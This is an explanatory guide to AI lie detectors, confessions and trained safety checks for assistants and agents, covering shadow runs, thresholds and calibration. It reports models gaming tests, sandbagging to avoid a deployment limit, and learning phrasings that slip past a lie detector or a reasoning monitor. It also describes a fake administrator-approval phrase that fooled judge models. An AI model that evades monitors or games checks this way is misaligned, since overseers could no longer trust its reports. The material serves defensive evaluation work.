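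A model could presumably lie in the confession too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. On a hard programming task, a model might have a 10% chance of writing a correct solution and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. In the confession, a false claim of success might also pass half the time, but an admission that identifies the exact trick is easy to verify and should pass more often.

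An experiment with the word-count task supports this argument. The researchers deliberately used a weak grader for both the answer and the confession. During training, the model got better at fooling the grader with its answers, but it also confessed more often, eventually in nearly 100% of the cases where it had failed. The result comes from one easily checked task, so it doesn't show that a model would admit to a goal it had reason to hide.

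Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Overall, the trained model was more likely to identify its bad behaviour as a failure to follow instructions. Results appeared to get worse in a test where the model is told that developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it had done so on purpose to stay under the limit.

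A confession can't reveal a mistake that the model hasn't noticed, and OpenAI found that genuine confusion caused almost all of the missed confessions. A confession also covers only the instructions that the model is asked to report on. In many of Barak and colleagues' comparisons, a monitor did better with the model's written reasoning than with its confession, though confessions helped in some cases. Those tests mostly measured whether a hint had influenced the model, a task poorly suited to confessions. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no reasoning, so they may be useful when there is nothing else to read. Both sets of results come from small-scale OpenAI experiments.

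A team that asks an ordinary model whether it misbehaved should also measure how often it falsely confesses. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four behaviours it had never been trained to show, such as inventing citations. It falsely confessed in answer to 17.5–20% of the questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

### When a model learns to escape the detector

Developers may want to use a lie detector in training, by rewarding answers that pass and penalising answers it flags. But a model can earn the same reward by telling lies the detector misses.

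Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with a dataset of about 65,000 paired answers, one truthful and one deceptive in each pair. In one example, the prompt records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer denies this when a finance director asks whether anything unusual has happened. Because a deceptive answer directly contradicts the information in the prompt, researchers can identify it without inferring a belief.

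They trained an activation probe on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a lie that the probe caught −1 and a lie that it missed 2. This imitates human raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless an alarm warns them. The simulated rater prefers the lie with probability

P(lie) = exp(*R*lie) / (exp(*R*lie) + exp(*R*truth))

where *R* is the value of each answer. An undetected lie therefore wins 73% of the time. For a detected lie, the formula gives 12%, although the paper states about 5%.

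The researchers then trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama in two ways. *GRPO* has the model write several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score well, so it can discover what works. *DPO* trains the model only on the fixed pairs of answers.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
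| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The share of lies jumped to more than 85% with GRPO once the detector caught fewer than about three-quarters of them, but stayed below 25% with DPO at realistic detection rates.

The point values suggest that the GRPO models learned which lies would escape. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, an average lie earns

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

At *t* = 0.7, lying earns an average of −0.1 points, well below the 1 point for telling the truth. Lying at random would earn more than telling the truth only if the detector caught fewer than a third of lies. A model that lies most of the time against a detector that catches 70% of lies must therefore be finding wordings that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave confirm that the trained models evaded the detector with very high probability.

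The strength of the model's tie to its original behaviour also mattered. GRPO maximises

reward − β × *D*

where *D* measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a β below 0.05 produced undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a large β brought lying close to zero. At the lowest setting, the lies all followed one template, which began with "[Responding with caution]". The model had apparently found a form of words that lowered the detector's score.

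Some of the evasive lies remained detectable. They scored just below the threshold used in training, but many scored higher than honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. They remained detectable only because the researchers applied the detector to the original model's activations, so training could not change the score the detector gave a particular text.

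The experiment is good evidence that evasion can happen and that the training method matters. The threshold of about three-quarters may not apply elsewhere, since the study used one synthetic dataset and fairly small models. A more accurate reward model generally led to more deception, so developers with better training systems may see more of it. Cundy and Gleave also cite an experiment at OpenAI in which Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model changed its reasoning to avoid the monitor.

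Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector in labelling only if it catches more than 90% of relevant lies. They also recommend choosing a training method such as DPO, keeping the model close to a trusted honest one, and monitoring it with a separate detector not used in training.

Product teams can create the same pressure by accident. Suppose a team logs its assistant's answers, discards those that a lie detector flags and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The only lies left in the training set will be those the detector missed. When the detector later flags fewer answers, the team can't tell whether the assistant lies less or has learned to word its lies differently. To find out, the team would need answers that people have labelled, or a detector that had no influence on the training data.

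### An audit signal, not an automatic block

Lie detectors can help auditors decide what to read. Suppose a team has 100,000 answers, 1,000 of them lies, and its detector flags 5% of the honest ones. The detection rates below come from the bell-curve table for AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.72.

| Lies in the traffic | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged | Share of flags that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
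| Detector does fairly well on them | 510 | 4,950 | 9% |
| Mostly new kinds | 210 | 4,950 | 4% |

A reviewer who reads flagged answers will find lies four to nine times as often as one who reads a random sample. That is useful if the reviewer can investigate them. Wang and colleagues found that most of their detectors flagged around 5% of answers to ordinary questions, and some of those answers contained errors. They think such detectors could plausibly help search old transcripts, but they aren't confident.

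If the same detector blocked answers automatically, it would stop 4,950 honest ones and still let through about half of the lies, or four-fifths if most of them were of new kinds. Raising the threshold would block fewer honest answers but let more lies through.

The evidence is even weaker that detectors can guarantee a model is hiding nothing. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" that detectors will be one tool among many in an audit from a "strong hope" that they will support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs. One such claim would be that there is at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a particular goal. They conclude that current methods are far from fulfilling the strong hope.

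Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is lying about a hidden goal, and uses a detector that catches 40% of such lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest denials. The detector's balanced accuracy is 0.65, the same as the Did-You-Lie probe's. If it flags the model's denial, the chance of a lie rises to 31%, but if it doesn't, the chance falls only to 7%. Rewording the question ten times may not help much, because the detector may miss the same lie every time.

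A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate, for instance by searching the training data, testing the model's behaviour in other situations or asking it again with an honesty prompt. In the hidden-goal setting, Wang and colleagues found that when they sampled four answers with such a prompt, at least one was honest about as often as a single answer from their best honesty-trained version. So an auditor who can verify a confession may learn more by repeating the question than by using a trained detector.

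## Putting a trained check into service beside the rules

A lie detector that is too weak to block answers can still run silently beside live traffic, and a stronger check should start the same way. A team can put a trained check into service in this order:

1. Run the check in shadow, so that it records verdicts while the old rules still make the decisions.
2. Label a sample of the items on which the check and the rules disagree.
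3. Choose a threshold, and decide whether to block, warn or ask for review above it.
4. Let the check act on a small share of traffic.
5. Extend it to all traffic and retire the rules that add nothing.

Spending caps, permission lists and revocation stay in code throughout.

### Shadow runs and disagreements with the rules

ezrules' *Shadow Deployment*, from the documentation of an open-source rule engine, treats shadow runs and backtests as complementary. A backtest runs the new version on stored events, which helps a team decide whether a change is worth pursuing. A shadow run uses live events as they arrive, so it can expose problems with this week's traffic that last month's logs don't contain.

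The shadow check also has to receive the items that the rules block, or the team can't compare the two. In this invented example, 100 of a million exchanges a day violate the policy:

| Flagged by | Exchanges | Violations among them |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and new check | 300 | 38 |
| Rules only | 2,700 | 2 |
| New check only | 790 | 52 |
| Neither | 996,210 | 8 |

The middle column comes from the logs, but people have to label exchanges to fill in the last one. At 30 seconds each, they could label all 790 in the third row in under seven hours. The bottom row is much harder to fill in, because a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 1% chance of containing any of the eight violations. A shadow run is therefore a good way to measure false blocks but a poor way to measure missed violations. The same limit applies to the 0.05% flag rate in Anthropic's shadow deployment. To estimate missed violations,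 the team needs examples from other sources, such as users' reports and held-out tests.

### Thresholds when violations are rare

The new check in this example misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable exchanges. If it blocked everything it flagged, the share of its blocks that were right would be

share right = *r*(1 − *m*) / ( *r*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*)*f* )

where *r* is the share of traffic that violates the policy, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate. The table applies the formula to four invented versions of the check:

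| Misses | False blocks | Violations caught | Acceptable exchanges stopped | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 95 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 90 | About 500 | 15% |
| 40% | 0.01% | 60 | About 100 | 38% |

Halving the false blocks almost doubles the value in the last column, while halving the misses barely changes it. Raising the original check's threshold could produce the results in the bottom row.

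Suppose each false block costs a shop $5 in help-desk time. At the original threshold, the check blocks about 11 acceptable exchanges for each violation, so blocking is better than doing nothing if the average violation costs more than about $56. But the shop could also use the higher threshold, so it should compare the two. The 930 exchanges that score between the thresholds contain 30 violations and 900 acceptable exchanges, so blocking them saves money only if the average violation costs more than $150. If violations cost $100 each, the shop should block only the exchanges above the higher threshold and find a cheaper way to handle those in between.

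It could send those 930 to reviewers. At two minutes each, that would take 31 hours of work a day to find 30 violations. A warning takes much less work, but the action goes ahead unless someone responds to it. A warning can help a user who is about to send a medical detail to the wrong person, though it won't stop someone who is trying to get another customer's address.

Reviewers also miss violations. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user to approve commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests, and many stop paying close attention. In "auto mode", a language model makes these decisions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers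 were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting its own product, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. A team can measure how many violations its reviewers catch by adding known ones to the review queue.

### Setting a threshold from past violations

*Conformal calibration* sets a threshold that bounds the average miss rate, without assuming that the scores follow any particular curve. The team takes *n* past violations that the check did not train on, scores them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target miss rate δ, it calculates

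*k* = (*n* + 1) × δ, rounded down

and flags anything that scores at least as high as the *k*-th lowest. With 99 past violations and a target of 5%, *k* is 5. If the five lowest scores are 0.08, 0.15, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.31, the threshold is 0.31.

A new violation from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The check misses it only if it is in the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is 5%. The proof in *CORA* (2026), which applies the method to agents that operate phone apps, counts the unseen case as a miss in advance. In this example, four past violations score below the threshold, and adding one for the unseen case makes five out of 100.

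Under this formula, a 5% target needs at least 19 violations. With 18, (18 + 1) × 0.05 is 0.95, which rounds down to zero, so no past score qualifies and the method must block everything. A 1% target needs at least 99.

The method does not limit false blocks. In one of Ray's tests with a 10% target, a judge built on the general model Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable items. Each calibration used only 17 or 18 violations, so *k* was 1 and the threshold was the lowest of their scores. More past violations would have allowed a less extreme threshold.

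The 5% is also an average over the samples of past violations the team could have drawn. With 99 violations, the true miss rate would be above 5% for about 44% of samples and above 9% for about one in 20. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter version that keeps the risk under the target with a confidence level the team chooses. This version usually needs more data and a more cautious threshold. For 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, an exact calculation requires at least 59 past violations, and a team with 99 would have to set its threshold at the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest.

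A single threshold may also hide weak performance on some kinds of input. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate threshold and risk limit for each type of field in a tool call. It warns that fields of the same type from one episode may be related, so the effective sample can be smaller than the number of fields. Ninety-nine violations by three attackers would have the same problem. The method can also control other errors, and *CARE* (2026) uses it to limit hallucinations in medical summaries.

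### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee holds only if new violations could have come from the same random draw as the past ones. This condition fails from the start if the team collected all its past violations from what the old rules blocked, because those violations are the easiest to recognise. It can also fail when the policy, language or product changes. Replacing the model behind the check changes the scores, so the team has to rescore the past violations and recalculate the threshold.

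Attackers can break the guarantee. Ray added a 16-token phrase claiming an administrator's approval to the text of 35 violations and had 11 judges score them again. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the miss rate clearly rose for eight of the judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B's rose from 23% to 80%. The other three judges showed no clear change, but Ray chose the phrase in advance and did not tune it to each judge.

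An agent that takes many actions needs a stricter target for each one. To keep the chance of an unsafe run of *H* actions below δ, Ray sets the target for each action at δ/*H*. A 5% limit over ten actions therefore requires a 0.5% target for each action and at least 199 past violations to calibrate on. A team with enough recorded runs can calibrate on whole runs instead and doesn't need to divide by *H*.

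If an attacker can raise the miss rate for each action by at most η, the limit for the run becomes δ + *H*η. With δ = 5%, *H* = 10 actions and η = 2 percentage points, the limit rises to 25%. A team can't establish η by trying a few attacks, because an attack it hasn't tried may work better.

### What an agent does after a block

A shadow run can't show how an agent will react when the check starts blocking. Ray proves this with two hypothetical agents that produce identical logs and scores until something blocks them. After a block, one stops safely and the other may try a new violation. The second agent needs much closer control, but no analysis of the shadow logs can tell the two apart.

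Ray's tests of live agents suggest that this matters in practice. Ray also tried a more permissive setup with a seven-billion-parameter judge, which blocked 12% of calls, compared with 78% for the strict judge. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 30, a difference that could be due to chance. In a matched rerun of 389 cases, 29 attacks succeeded only without the permissive judge and 22 succeeded only with it. Some of the 22 may reflect variation between runs, but the experiment showed no clear benefit.

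A check can block fewer acceptable actions if it keeps a record of what it has already blocked. In an example Ray calculates, an agent gets one retry after a block. The retry always receives the same score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the first attempt scored high and 2% of the time if it scored low. With the chance of an unsafe run limited to 5%, the best policy with memory blocks an average of 0.55 acceptable actions per run. The best policy that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and the best single threshold blocks 1.14.

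Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent try another approach after a blocked action, up to a limit. Anthropic calls the check a classifier, but it is Claude Sonnet 4.6 prompted to judge the agent's actions. The judge first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and reasons about the action only if that answer is to block. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, the system ends the process.

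| Stage | False blocks: 10,000 internal tool calls | Misses: 52 real dangerous actions | Misses: 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false blocks but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first had caught. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it.

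False blocks do less harm if the agent can continue after them. If each acceptable call has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, a session with 200 such calls has a 55% chance of at least one false block. Ending the session each time would make long tasks impractical, whereas a retry may take only a few seconds.

### Acting on a small share of traffic

Shadow logs don't show how users react to blocks, so the next step is to let the check act for a few users. The team should choose these users at random and keep each user in the same group. If it chose individual messages instead, a user could resend a blocked message and get it through the second time.

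With 1% of the invented traffic, the check would flag about 11 exchanges a day, and roughly one of those would be a violation. The team would need weeks to collect enough flags for a useful comparison, or it could move to 5% and get about 55 a day. It should compare completed tasks, complaints and repeated attempts between the two groups. For an agent, matched test runs can cover attacks that would be unsafe to try on customers. The caps and other exact rules apply to both groups.

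### Retiring rules and keeping exact ones

Every rule that stays can add false blocks. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* calculates that five checks in a row, each with 90% accuracy, would block 41% of legitimate traffic. This assumes that each check wrongly blocks 10% of acceptable items and that errors are independent. The real total may be lower because old rules often overlap. The team can measure it by counting what each rule blocks that no other check does.

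Over four weeks, the 2,700 rule-only blocks a day in the invented example add up to 75,600:

| Old rule | Blocks that the new check didn't flag | Violations in a labelled sample | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 70,000 | 0 of 100 | Move to shadow, then retire |
| Pattern for a name and "address" | 5,550 | 0 of 100 | Move to shadow, then retire |
| Known malicious links | 50 | 48 of 50 | Keep, and add the cases to the training data |

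A sample of 100 with no violations is still consistent with a violation rate of almost 4%, so the team shouldn't delete the word list immediately. It can keep the list running for another month without blocking anything, and label more of the list's matches.

Caps, permissions and revocation stay in place even if they rarely block anything, because persuasive wording can't change their result. Adding "preapproved" to an email may lower a judge's score, but it doesn't change a recipient's running total or restore access that the user has revoked. Teams may also keep a few bans on actions too destructive to leave to a judge. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block commands such as recursive deletes outright while using auto mode for other work.

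Rules that allow actions need a separate review, because they can keep dangerous actions from reaching the check. Auto mode lets file reads and edits inside the project proceed without calling the judge. But it suspends broad permissions that users set earlier, such as permission to run any Python script, because these would let the most dangerous commands skip the judge.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test in which 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority got through. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 bypassed the judge because allow rules exempted them. The judge missed about 70% of the actions that did reach it, compared with 17% in Anthropic's data. The test used constructed scenarios and BestHub's account is second-hand, so the results are weak evidence of how often such actions would get through in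 ordinary use. They still show why a team should count the actions its allow rules exempt.

### AgentTrust's learning loop

A judge's verdicts can also produce new rules. In *AgentTrust*, when the judge finds a lexical violation that the rules missed, the system turns the violation's fixed feature into a rule, and the judge isn't called for the next identical command. Semantic violations have no such feature, so the system stores past cases as precedents and adds similar ones to the judge's prompt.

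Yang first tested whether the system could skip the judge and reuse the verdict from the most similar past case. This was right only about 58% of the time, close to what always choosing the most common verdict would achieve. Dangerous and acceptable versions of an action look alike, so the search often finds the wrong one. Giving precedents to the judge worked better, but only when the system chose them carefully:

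| Precedents given to the judge | Correct verdicts on 98 semantic cases |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| The judge's own past verdicts | 72% |
| Past cases with correct labels | 79% |
| Past verdicts on which two judges agreed | 84% |

Requiring two judges to agree raised the share of correct precedents from 70% to 97%, but it discarded 38% of the candidates and needed a second judge call for each. The last row scores higher than the row with correct labels, which Yang had described as the ceiling, so with only 98 cases some of the differences may be noise. Both judges can also make the same mistake, which the system would then store as a precedent.

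Yang then simulated 30 streams of 1,500 actions. As rules and precedents accumulated, the share of actions that needed a judge fell from 50% to 44%, and accuracy on the semantic cases left to the judge rose from 71% to 80%. Overall accuracy rose only from 84% to 85%. The simulation replayed verdicts that Yang had already collected with and without precedents, and apparently drew on the same small test set, so the 45,000 actions amount to far fewer independent tests. The replay shows that the parts can work together, but live traffic could bring new attacks and errors that reinforce each other.

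The paper also reports that the system never blocked an acceptable action outright in the replay. That follows partly from the design. One passage limits the judge to warning or requesting review when it overrides a rule, but another also lets it block, so the exact limit is unclear. A judge that can only warn cannot stop a dangerous action, because AgentTrust runs an action after a warning. A team that copies the design should count reviews and warnings as well as blocks. It should also test each new rule with a backtest and a shadow run, because a rule learned from one wrong verdict will repeat the error every time it matches.

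### Keeping the check in working order

The policy, training data, model and threshold have to change together. If lawyers permit something the policy used to forbid, the old labels for it are wrong, and a threshold based on them is no longer valid. The team should therefore give each combination a version number and keep the test results with it.

*Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026), a paper on hidden marks in generated text, describes a record of this kind. It contains the written policy, the software, the test results and the settings chosen for each rule. Each rule is marked either as having passed every requirement or as a "best effort", with the unmet requirements listed. A safety team could use the same two labels so that nobody mistakes a check that failed its Polish test for one that passed.

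Detailed labels on training examples make a guard's failures easier to trace. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) trains a multilingual guard model on examples labelled with fine subcategories of the policy, although the guard returns only a verdict and a broad category. When the guard fails, its developers can find the part of the policy involved and generate more examples for it.

An alarm on the daily number of flags will detect some problems and miss others. In the invented example, the check flags about 1,090 exchanges a day. If a product launch doubles its false blocks, the count jumps to about 2,090. If the check stops catching violations altogether, the count falls only to about 1,000, which could pass for a quiet day. The team needs a separate measurement for each kind of failure:

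| Failure | Measurement that shows it |
|---|---|
| Too many false blocks | Labels on a random sample of blocks |
| New kinds of violation get through | Share of newly reported violations that score below the threshold |
| A software or model update changes the scores | A fixed set of test items, run every day |
| Agents get around blocks | Matched runs with and without the check |
| Reviewers approve without reading | Share of planted violations that they stop |
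| Allow rules hide dangerous actions | Labels on a sample of exempted actions |
| The check is down or skipped | Share of actions with no recorded verdict |

For the second row, the team should use violations found without the check. If the team set the threshold to miss 5% of violations, and 15 of the next 100 found this way score below it, the team should recalibrate. The daily test set won't reveal this problem because it doesn't include attackers' new inputs.

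Appeals help with the first row, but the share that succeed is not the false-block rate, because many people never appeal. A sudden rise in successful appeals about one subject is still a useful warning. A person, not the check, should decide each appeal.

The team must also decide in advance what happens when the check fails to answer. Splunk distinguishes failing closed (blocking the request), for safety, from failing open (letting it through), for a smoother experience. The choice can depend on the action. A payments assistant could hold transfers until the check returns, but continue to answer questions about opening hours with only the rules running. Eisele keeps outage behaviour in configuration files alongside the thresholds, and the sample program waits up to 60 seconds for the guard model. That may suit an overnight job, but most people in a chat won't wait that long. The team can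 test its choice by switching the check off on a test system and trying to make a transfer.

Finally, each decision needs a record that someone outside the team can follow. This one is invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Message reference and hash, with the text in restricted storage |
| Rules | Access not revoked; no cap involved |
| Trained check | Score 0.44, threshold 0.31 |
| Versions | Policy 12, model 5, threshold set on 3 August from 99 violations |
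| Action | Held for review |
| Outcome | Reviewer released it after four minutes: customer asked about own order |

Keeping the text out of the main log limits how many people can read a customer's messages. An auditor with permission can retrieve the text, run it through model 5 and confirm the score of 0.44. The auditor can then read the reviewer's note to learn why the shop released a message that scored above the threshold.
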